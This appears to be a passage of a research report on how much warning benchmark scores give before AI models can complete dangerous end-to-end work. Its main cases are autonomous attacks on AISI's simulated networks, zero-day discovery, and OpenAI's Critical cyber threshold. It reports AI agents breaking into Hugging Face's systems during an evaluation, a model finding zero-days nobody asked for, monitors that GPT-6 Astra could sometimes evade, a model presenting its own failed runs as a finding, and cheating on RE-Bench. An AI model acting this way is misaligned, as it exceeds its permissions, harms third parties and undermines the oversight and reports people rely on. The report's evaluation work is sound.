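We can test the formula that converts task length into months on this case. In February 2026, Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks. The Last Ones takes a human expert about 20 hours, so the horizon had to grow by a factor of 1.67, or 0.74 doublings. With a doubling time of four months, that takes about three months. The formula therefore predicts that the best model would succeed in half of its attempts around May.

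The best model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts in April and 6 of 10 in May. Ten attempts per checkpoint are too few to confirm the forecast to within a few weeks, although it looks that accurate. A model with a true success rate of 50% would succeed three or fewer times in 17% of such tests and six or more times in 38%. Both checkpoints are therefore consistent with a true rate of 50%, in which case the best model reached that rate in April.

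The starting figure is much less certain than the result makes it look. METR's first estimate for Opus 4.6 was 14.5 hours, and Aigazine gave its 95% confidence interval as 6 to 98 hours. METR corrected an error in its curve fitting on March 3, and *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) gives the figure of about 12 hours. The formula would have put the crossing in September 2026 with a horizon of 6 hours, and in May 2025, nine months before Opus 4.6 existed, with a horizon of 98 hours. One of the method's main authors had warned in a January post for METR (2026) that many people overstate its precision. METR now labels any horizon above 16 hours as unreliable, so its data cannot confirm that Mythos Preview's horizon had reached 20 hours when the model began finishing the range.

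The forecast also depends on which model it starts from. METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a time horizon of 320 minutes. Starting from that model, the same calculation gives July 2026, about two months later than the actual date.

A more serious problem is that the curve behind the formula overestimated Opus 4.6. On METR's curve, a model with a 12-hour horizon should succeed at 20-hour tasks about 39% of the time, so Opus 4.6 should have finished about four of its ten attempts. It finished none. If the attempts were independent, the chance of ten failures was below 1%. Repeated attempts at one task tend to go the same way, so the true chance was higher, but the more likely explanation is that The Last Ones was harder for Opus 4.6 than its length in human hours suggested. The next model then improved by more than the trend predicted. The formula got the date about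 right because these two errors roughly cancelled out.

Starting from the AI Security Institute's own cyber suite makes this forecast far less accurate than starting from METR's tasks, even though METR's are mostly software work. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. On METR's curve, that implies a 50% horizon of about 80 minutes, nearly four doublings short of 20 hours. At AISI's eight-month doubling time, models would have reached even odds of completing The Last Ones in spring 2028. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, they would have done so in spring 2027, which is still about a year too late. Sonnet 4.5 wasn't the strongest cyber model at the time, and starting from a better one would have made both dates somewhat earlier.

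Much of the remaining error probably comes from the token budget. No model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, twelve times what AISI allowed for each narrow task. For one recent model, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the 80% horizon from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours. That sixfold increase equals about a year of progress at 4.7 months per doubling.

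So the formula's date can be within weeks of the right one or about two years late, depending on whose horizon figure is used. It still correctly showed that the whole attack was close. With a 12-hour horizon and a 20-hour task, less than one doubling remained, so a government should have expected the attack within months.

### Open-weight models as a second measurement

Developers of *open-weight* models publish the trained parameters, so anyone can download, run and modify the models. These models have trailed the best closed ones, and their lag offers another way to compare component tasks with complete attacks. If only component skills mattered, an open model should be equally far behind on both.

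AISI found that GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks at the time of its comparison, was further behind the Opus models on a simulated network attack than on narrow tasks. GLM-5.2 was released in June 2026. On the narrow tasks, it performed about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, at all four levels of difficulty. On The Last Ones, the simulated attack, it only got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, while Opus 4.6 went on to average 16 steps.

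DeepSeek's V4-Pro showed a similar pattern. On narrow tasks it matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older than V4-Pro, but on The Last Ones it scored below Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older than V4-Pro and had not been a leading cyber model when it was new. Both open models were at least two or three months further behind the frontier on a whole attack than their component scores suggested.

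This measure compares two developers' models at the same moment, whereas lead time follows the best models over time. But it does show that two models with equal component scores can differ in how far they get through a complete attack, which is a problem for a warning system based on component scores. AISI treats the result from its ranges as the weaker evidence, because it has many narrow tasks and only a few ranges. AISI also cannot tell from the results whether a model stalled because it lacked the skill for one particular step or because it could not keep a long plan going.

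The gap closed quickly in any case. On July 16, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and planned to publish its weights later that month. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models.

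Kimi K3's lag depends on the measure. Its average was close to that of Opus 4.6, which was five months older. But Opus 4.6 never finished an attack, and the first model that did was only a little over three months older than Kimi K3. The two institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks without human help once someone had given it access, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Nobody can withdraw a model after its weights are public. A halt triggered by the first finished attack in April would have had to stop a Chinese developer as well as two American ones within about three months, and probably sooner, since most of Kimi K3's training must have happened before its release.

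## A hardened network and the building of new exploits

A model that finished The Last Ones might still have failed against a careful company. After Claude Mythos Preview finished that range in April 2026, AISI built a series of harder ones. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no planted attack route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models have already solved it.

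### Zero Energy

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does commercially sensitive research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the American security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the network has separate corporate, management and research sections. Its protections include a dedicated workstation for administrators and software that automatically blocks suspicious activity. The models started with a connection to the network but no login details. Their only goal was to gain administrative control of the research section, and AISI gave them no advice on how to do it.

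| Model | Released | Completed runs that reached the goal | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A technical fault unrelated to the model cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that some news coverage compared making a test with passing it when it contrasted the five months of building with those five hours. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (quoted in Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

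AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results measure what the models can do rather than what a member of the public could get them to do. That is the right way to test for dating a capability's arrival. The more important caveats are that no security team watched the network or responded to the attack, and that a configuration error let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines, so they effectively started inside the network. AISI plans to test outside and inside starts separately in the next version of the range.

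Zorz lists some smaller differences between the test network and a real one. One standard Windows protection was off because it worked badly with the simulation software, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onward. The network was also small, with no cloud services and no real users. A small network gives an attacker fewer ways in but also less to search. But AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", because better tools, a larger budget or human guidance could improve on them.

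### From never to always in one generation

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, which are one model generation apart, within about two months of each other. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all eleven runs, but its true success rate could be below 100%. If the runs were independent, a model with a true rate of 76% would succeed in all eleven about 5% of the time. Even a rise to 76% would have been very fast. If GPT-5.6 Sol's true rate was 10%, reaching 76% would take 5.6 doublings of the time horizon on METR's curve, or 20 months at the latest doubling time of 3.6 months. On the steeper curve that fits Zhao's estimates for single tasks, it would take 1.5 doublings, or five and a half months.

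A single missing skill would explain the jump better than steady growth in task length would. AISI observed both Astra models doing what it calls "original and experimental security research". They formed hypotheses about the systems, designed experiments to test these, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its ranges before. If the network required such research at some point, that step may have been what stopped GPT-5.6 Sol. This evidence is only suggestive, because the earlier ranges had planted routes and gave models less reason to experiment.

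Testers should also be careful with the word "never". AISI grants that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. When the consulting firm Booz Allen tested 18 models on a live network, only Claude Mythos finished, but the gap closed once the firm gave the models a cheap piece of supporting software, according to Constantin (2026) in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*. If GPT-5.6 Sol needed only better tools, models were able to take over Zero Energy by July rather than September.

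AISI has not yet tested other developers' models on Zero Energy either, so an earlier model might have been able to solve it. On the published results, five months passed between the first completed attack on a weakly defended network and the release of a model that reliably took over a hardened one. Resolving either uncertainty could only shorten that interval.

### Three levels of test

The security company Irregular tested the same two generations on tasks of increasing realism, in work with OpenAI. Its Atomic Challenges are component tasks. CyScenarioBench consists of ten multi-stage attacks in which the model has to plan, adapt and recover from failures along the way. FrontierCyber sets 226 challenges on current, real software and hardware, without planted weaknesses. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

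| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Single challenges: network attack | 94% | 100% |
| Single challenges: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Single challenges: evasion | 51% | 52% |
| Multi-stage scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Real targets: easy | 14% | 63% |
| Real targets: medium | 15% | 30% |
| Real targets: hard | 17% | 39% |
| Real targets: elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on single challenges gave some warning. A rule that triggered at 80% on both network attack and exploitation would have triggered no later than that model, which still failed nearly three-quarters of the multi-stage scenarios. But the scores had almost no room left to rise, so they could not show how close the next jump was.

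Under the chain rule, a small gain in success per step can greatly increase the share of scenarios completed. A model that succeeds at 94% of steps and completes 27% of scenarios is in effect getting through about 21 steps. Increasing its success per step to 97.5% would raise its completion rate to 59%. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the network challenges, so by the same rule it should have completed every scenario. It completed 59%, which means the real steps must be harder than the isolated ones, or linking them together must itself be difficult.

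The multi-stage scores were a more useful warning than Zero Energy, because they showed that GPT-5.6 Sol could already complete some long attacks when it would have scored zero on Zero Energy. But they were a poor guide to how fast models would improve. On METR's curve, going from 27% to 59% takes about 2.3 doublings, or eight months at the latest rate. The next model did it in about two months.

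Irregular sorted the challenges on real targets by predicted difficulty, but GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard ones than on the easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard ones than on the medium ones. A halt that waits for models to reach a certain tier would therefore rely on people's guesses about what is difficult for AI. The zero on the elite tier isn't very reassuring either, because GPT-5.6 Sol also scored zero on Zero Energy, and the next generation got a perfect score.

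### New flaws and familiar ones

An *exploit* is a program or technique that uses a flaw in software to do something the software's owner has not allowed. A *zero-day* is a flaw the software's makers do not yet know about and so have not fixed. Writing an exploit for a known flaw is a component task, while finding a zero-day and turning it into a working attack is much closer to completing a dangerous task end to end.

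GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop exploits from known flaws. OpenAI worried that those flaws might have been in the model's training data, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious browser flaws that had become public more recently. The model scored 39.0% on that version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Familiarity may not explain the whole drop, because the newer flaws may also have been harder. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports a score of 42.4% on ExploitGym, another test of exploit development.

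Either way, the lower figure is a problem for a warning system. Governments that wanted a clean test of the component skill would sensibly have chosen the version with recent flaws, and might have set the trigger at 50%. GPT-6 Astra would not have reached that trigger, even though it took over Zero Energy in every completed run and, while working on the new benchmark, found and used two zero-days that nobody had asked it to find. The lead time would have been negative, because the model succeeded end to end before reaching the trigger.

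Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could discover and exploit zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, in widely used software and mobile devices. Some of these successes were partial. For one attack on a browser component, the testers had turned off a protection that ordinary users have, so a complete attack would have needed another flaw to get past it.

### OpenAI's Critical threshold

The "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework resembles an end-to-end task. A model reaches it if it can either carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal, or find zero-days of every severity in many well-protected, critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help. OpenAI first treated a model as "High", the level below, in February 2026, and it also rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High".

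OpenAI announced on August 7 that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which was still in development. Staff had reached this conclusion the night before, from tests run over the previous few days, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company isolated its test environments more tightly, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, protected its weights more strongly, and extended automated monitoring to all uses of Astra as an agent, including in training. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. It also said it would work with government agencies and selected safety organizations to test the model.

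OpenAI did stop some training that summer, but it did so because its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cyber evaluation. Astra was not involved. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company then paused certain frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, while it secured its training systems. It held back some larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and restarted the large run on August 28.

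Four days later, on September 1, OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold. Besides the benchmark scores, it cited expert-led tests in which the model found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release of GPT-6 Astra on September 3, first to a limited set of organizations and then more widely. The public version restricted advanced cyber work, which OpenAI at first allowed only for a small group of testers.

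OpenAI judged that these safeguards reduced the risk enough to release Astra. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to break security rules. But monitoring had become a weaker safeguard as the model became more capable. OpenAI found that its monitors were less reliable at detecting Astra's intentions, and that Astra could sometimes evade them when testers told it to.

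The warning lasted about six months if measured from the first High rating to the day OpenAI could no longer rule out Critical, but only 27 days if measured from the public statement to the release. The example in the 2023 framework described six months' notice. In August, the public learned of the danger only after the company had a model that might pose it.

OpenAI was able to add safeguards in four weeks, but by the August statement it was too late for a government to prevent the model by stopping new training. To have six months, a government would have had to act on the High rating in February. Outside confirmation came on December 1, almost three months after the release, when AISI's results appeared. AISI says they support the Critical rating.

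### Defended networks

Nobody has yet shown that a model can defeat the best defenses. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets. Zero Energy was hardened but had no defenders to detect and remove an intruder. AISI therefore cannot say whether the models could avoid detection, keep their access or do damage in a live network.

Most companies are not that well protected. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thinks the latest models could, and probably would, compromise some British companies, given the level of security the agency usually sees. 陈 (2026) also reports, in *OpenAI五小时攻破最难“黑客考题”*, the agency's warning that open-weight models, which trail the best models by four to six months, will probably have similar abilities in 2027.

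Attacks outside the laboratory have so far been less inventive. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that the models from four companies that reached real systems during tests in the summer of 2026 mostly got in by basic means. In November the NCSC described a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but said that none of the weaknesses involved were new. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency attributes the falling cost of such attacks mostly to freely available attack software, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. These attacks are weak evidence of what the strongest models could do without their safeguards.

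Getting past active defenders depends heavily on evasion, the one skill in Irregular's single challenges that barely improved between the two generations. An attacker that had to escape notice at four separate points would succeed 7% of the time if its chance at each was 52%, and 66% of the time if it was 90%. Attacks on defended networks may therefore take longer to arrive than the attack on Zero Energy did, but a large improvement in evasion could eliminate that delay in a single generation.

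## Software and mathematics, from passing tests to finishing real work

AISI's cyber results go back only to 2023 and cover a handful of simulated networks. Software and mathematics have longer records, and in both fields AI systems have gone from short exercises to work that people wanted done. Success is harder to judge in software than in a simulated attack, because an automatic check can show that an attacker has reached the database, but another programmer usually has to decide whether a fix is good enough to keep.

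### From short functions to real repairs

In July 2021 OpenAI published HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. A model reads a description of a function (a small piece of a program) and writes the code, which a computer runs against a few tests. OpenAI's Codex solved 29% of the problems on the first try. GPT-4 solved 67% in March 2023, and by mid-2024 the best models solved more than 90%.

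Programmers spend much of their time on code that somebody else wrote, and have to find the right place to make a change. SWE-bench, which researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago published in October 2023, tests this with 2,294 problems reported in 12 open-source Python projects. According to Epoch AI, the model gets a description of the problem and the code as it stood before the repair, and writes a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. One set of tests then checks whether the patch solves the problem, and another checks whether everything that used to work still does.

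At first the best model solved about 2% of the problems. OpenAI had programmers check them for fairness and released 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the best models of early 2025 scored 40–52% on that set. Models took almost two years to go from solving two-thirds of HumanEval to about half of SWE-bench Verified. Progress then sped up. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set from September 2025, was about 23% at launch. Nine months later Claude Fable 5 scored 80.3%, according to LeoDex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5*.

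### What maintainers would accept

METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes an open-source project accepts, to review 296 AI-written patches as if they were real proposals. The maintainers came from three of the projects in SWE-bench. The patches covered 95 problems and came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. METR also included 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before, and did not tell the maintainers who or what had written each patch. The maintainers approved only 68% of the human patches, so METR expressed each model's score as a share of that rate.

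Even after that correction, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged their patches than on the automatic tests. Some rejected patches were only badly written, but others broke other parts of the program or failed to fix the reported problem.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that developers often write a test to check one particular change, so it rejects other correct solutions. This was rare in METR's sample. Maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests on 27 problems and found that the tests had rejected a valid patch on only one.

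The 24-point gap equals roughly ten months of progress on the tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, passed the tests on 30 of the 95 problems, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, passed them on 63, a rise of about 28 points a year. METR also found that the maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, which would lengthen the lag to about sixteen months. But METR considers this weak evidence, and the difference shrinks to a statistically insignificant 4.1 points a year when only record-setting models are included.

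Both figures probably overstate how far the models' ability lagged. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor normally gets comments and revises. METR expects that better instructions would resolve many of the objections, and does not regard the result as a fundamental limit. However, it asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, and the repairs were small, with the human versions changing about 17 lines on average.

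### Half a million lines in eleven days

Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, has more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so kept causing crashes. Another language, Rust, catches many of these mistakes before the program can run. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner had Claude translate all of Bun into Rust in May 2026.

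The old version had 535,496 lines in 1,448 files. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked on it at once. One copy translated a file, two others looked for bugs, and a fourth made the corrections. The two reviewers saw only the resulting code and were told to assume it was wrong. This produced up to 1,300 lines a minute, none of which worked at first. The agents then fixed the compile errors, and after that the test failures. Within two days of the first full test run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. Eleven days after the start, Bun passed its entire test suite, which makes more than a million checks, on all six platforms. The agents had not skipped or deleted any tests.

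The work cost about $165,000 at public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. The translation introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed. Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code has run on the new version since June 17, and Willison (2026) found traces of the new version in an ordinary installation.

Three years of engineers' work is about 6,000 hours, and the agents finished the rewrite earlier than METR's time horizons would predict for a single task of that length. METR doesn't consider its time horizons reliable above 16 hours, and growing from 16 hours to 6,000 takes 8.6 doublings, which at the latest rate would take 31 months, until the end of 2028. But METR would not count the rewrite as one 6,000-hour task, because many people could have translated separate files at the same time. The test suite also showed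 the agents what was still broken as they worked.

The agents also had human help. Sumner spent about three hours planning the translation with Claude, watched the work for most of the eleven days and had the agents' instructions changed when something went wrong. Early on, for example, he had them changed to forbid commands that interfered with other agents' unfinished work. So the rewrite was not strictly end-to-end, but it still matters for estimates of lead time. If a dangerous task splits into parts that a computer can check, its length in human hours could make it look years further off than it is.

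### Ordinary work at a research group

Most office work doesn't come with a million automatic checks. In October 2026 Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers and research planning (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got a workspace, a Google account and roughly the background a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

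Epoch scored the results against the requirements it sets for its employees, with 100% meaning that Epoch could hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest score, at 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In November Epoch tested six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on its index of AI benchmarks. None met the standard for an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

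Hong and colleagues point out that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of these results if a person had submitted it, so a score of 65% does not mean that two-thirds of the tasks were done. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was studying, which would have misled anyone who trusted the report.

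The chain rule gives a rough idea of how far models are from finishing whole tasks reliably. If a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one 65% of the time, independently of the others, it will meet all ten about 1% of the time. To meet all ten half the time, it would need to meet each one about 93% of the time. Real requirements aren't independent, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that the average score could rise by nearly 30 points and people would still have to check the work.

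The remaining faults may also be hard to test for, because testers can't easily write a component task for a weakness they can't describe. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, finds that the model still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks, but that its weaknesses are harder to describe because they no longer come from simple errors.

### From school problems to open ones

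Mathematics followed a similar path to software. In March 2021 researchers at Berkeley published MATH, a collection of 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, and the best model solved less than 7%. Google's Minerva solved half of them in June 2022. On GSM8K, a set of word problems for younger pupils, GPT-4 scored 92% in March 2023.

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is much harder. Contestants get nine hours over two days for six problems, and each solution has to be a complete proof. In July 2024 Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal, but people had first translated the problems into a formal language, and some solutions took up to three days. A year later, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, working in ordinary English, each solved five of the six problems within the contestants' time limit and scored 35 points,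 enough for gold.

FrontierMath, which Epoch AI launched in November 2024, contains research-level mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. The best models then solved under 2% of them. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of the hardest tier, according to the newsletter Latent Space.

By then AI was already working on unsolved problems. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reports that in November a research system built on an unreleased Anthropic model proved a 2008 conjecture about quantum computing by its third day of work. OpenAI's AI produced a proof in Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics physicists use to describe the forces between elementary particles. The written version runs to 1,147 pages. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reports that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed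 the version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

The Yang–Mills proof came at most sixteen months after the gold medals, much sooner than the time-horizon formula would have predicted. IMO contestants have an average of an hour and a half per problem. If the proof would have taken a mathematician only one year, or about 2,000 hours, the formula would predict a gap of 10.4 doublings, which is just over three years at the latest rate. A proof that long would surely have taken people more than a year, which would make the predicted gap even longer.

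FrontierMath scores gave hardly any warning that AI would help solve open problems. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, GPT-6 Astra had already helped solve long-open problems by the time it was released with a near-perfect score on the test. A halt triggered by a 90% score would have come after those results. A halt triggered by the IMO gold medals would have come more than a year before them, although in July 2025 few governments would have considered solving competition problems, six in all, a reason to stop training.

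Developers also had an advantage with open problems that they lacked at the Olympiad, where a model had to answer the questions it was given. They can try many open problems and publish the ones the model solves, so an AI system may prove several famous conjectures and still fail at most others. A criminal has the same advantage if he can choose among thousands of companies and needs only a few to be vulnerable.

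### When a computer can check the result

The records in software and mathematics suggest that AI systems move fairly quickly from passing tests to finishing real work when a computer can check that work, but that a gap remains when people have to judge it.

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 67% on HumanEval, March 2023 | About half of SWE-bench Verified, early 2025 | About 23 months |
| About half of SWE-bench Verified, early 2025 | Bun passes its full test suite, May 2026 | About 15 months |
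| 92% on school word problems, March 2023 | IMO gold, July 2025 | 28 months |
| IMO gold, July 2025 | Yang–Mills proof, by November 2026 | 16 months |
| About half of SWE-bench Verified, early 2025 | Work that meets Epoch's standard for an employee | Not reached after about 21 months |

With an automatic check, developers can train a model on millions of tasks without paying people to grade the answers. The model can also use the check while it works to find its mistakes and try again. In the earlier example of a 32-step task, noticing and retrying failed steps raised the agent's success rate from 3% to 72%.

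Proof checkers do the same for mathematics. Linford (2026) reports in *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* that Fable 5.2 built a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. In a proof that long, one undetected mistake can invalidate every step that follows. Lean reports the mistake to the model at the faulty step. People still have to check that the theorem stated in Lean is the one they meant to prove, but that takes far less work than checking every line of the proof.

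The pattern has exceptions in both directions. AI is still uneven at games, even though a computer can always check who has won. Mantell and Stewart report that in the card game Slay the Spire, the best models took six months to go from struggling to win at all to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. At the hardest difficulty, the best model won 20%, compared with an estimated 85% for top human players. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reports that models showed little sign of learning from experience when they played the complex game Earthborne Rangers repeatedly. A likely reason is that a player can't tell from a loss which of several hundred decisions was the bad one, whereas a failing test in Bun pointed to a particular fault.

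People graded the 2025 IMO proofs, and the models still earned gold. Epoch's staff judge charts by eye, but they dropped a basic chart-making task from their test because Fable 5.1 already produced an acceptable chart on its first try most of the time. The gap between passing tests and finishing real work can therefore close even when people judge the results. Mathematicians mostly agree on whether a proof is correct, and a simple chart leaves little to disagree about. The maintainers in METR's study had no such settled standard, since they rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had once accepted.

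When the standard is loose, people can also disagree about whether the gap has closed. After using more than 20 billion tokens of GPT-6 Astra on practical tasks, Latent Space counted it among the first models that are fully capable AI engineers. A few weeks later, Epoch's staff gave the same model 65%. They had tested it on different work, but a treaty that waited for AI to match a professional would run into this kind of dispute.

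Network attacks are more like the Bun rewrite than like office work, because an attacker learns within seconds whether a password works. This fits how quickly models went from partial to complete attacks on AISI's networks. Evasion is different, because an intruder may never learn which action gave it away. It was also the skill that barely improved between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

The models are improving fast even on work that people judge. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI completes real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and web applications, to a professional standard. The best result rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). On METR's curve, that rise equals 3.4 doublings of the time horizon in nine months, slightly faster than the latest rate for software. If the odds of success kept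 growing at that pace, the best model would complete half the projects by about March 2027.

Two results are a weak basis for a forecast, and better tools may explain some of the rise. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* says each agent had up to 24 hours of computing time, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI agent to criticize its drafts as a demanding client would. Such a critic is a rough substitute for an automatic test. If AI critics become reliable, AI performance on work that now depends on human judgment could start to improve as quickly as on work that a computer can check.

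## Research engineering tests and the automation of AI research

Much of AI research is programming whose results a computer can check, as it could with the Bun rewrite. Researchers also have to decide which experiments are worth running, and no program can score that. AI systems that could do both would be able to build their own successors. According to *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, some economic models predict that progress that would take many years at the current rate would then take months.

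Faster research counts as a dangerous capability, even though it doesn't hurt anyone by itself, because it would make all the others arrive sooner and leave less time between a warning and the danger. If research moved twice as fast, models would go from one-hour tasks to 20-hour tasks in eight months instead of the current 16.

### RE-Bench

In November 2024 METR published RE-Bench, a set of seven tasks that resemble the daily work of engineers at AI companies. In one, the agent has to make code for graphics chips run faster. In another, it has to repair a language model whose internal representations of words have been scrambled. Each task comes with a working but poor solution and a program that scores any improvement. The starting solution scores 0 and an expert's reference solution scores 1, so a solution better than the expert's scores above 1.

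Human experts who tried the same tasks had a median score of 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight, so their score rose more than fivefold when their time quadrupled. The AI agents of 2024 started faster and then leveled off. METR found that the agents scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours, slightly lower when both had eight, and half as high when both had 32.

By April 2025 the best agent, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored roughly 0.6 on RE-Bench, close to the median for humans given eight hours. It made several attempts and kept the highest-scoring one, a method that works only when a program can rank the attempts. On one task the model cheated so consistently that forecasters who used the benchmark left that task out.

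### From a perfect score to a superhuman coder

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) is the most explicit attempt so far to estimate a lead time for AI research. Lifland and Jurkovic worked with the forecasting company FutureSearch to support *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems speed up their own development. Their starting threshold was a score of 1.5 on RE-Bench, which they called saturation. They estimated that the best human would average about 1.5, and that this score would beat about 95% of the human attempts.

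Their end-to-end threshold was a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, and do it 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many copies of the system as it has research engineers, using 5% of its computing budget. The definition leaves out coming up with research ideas and choosing between them.

The forecasters listed what an AI system that had saturated RE-Bench would still be unable to do. They turned each item into a milestone harder than the one before, and estimated how many months it would take to get from one to the next if AI kept improving at its 2024 pace. These are their medians, in months:

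| Gap | What the system must newly do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Finish software projects that take a person about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | Change over 20,000 lines in files that total over 500,000 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | Work from a vague description, without ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Handle several projects that depend on each other | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
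| Specialization | Do the exact projects that AI companies pursue | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | Do all this 30 times as fast, with 30 times as many copies as engineers | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Other gaps | Overcome whatever the forecasters did not foresee | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Total | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The largest item for Lifland and Jurkovic comes from the same formula that converts task length into months. Lifland's ranges imply that a system that had just saturated RE-Bench would have an 80% time horizon of under three hours and would need one of about 90 hours, which is five doublings away. At three months per doubling, the middle of Lifland's range, that would take 15 months. The full simulation gave 18 months.

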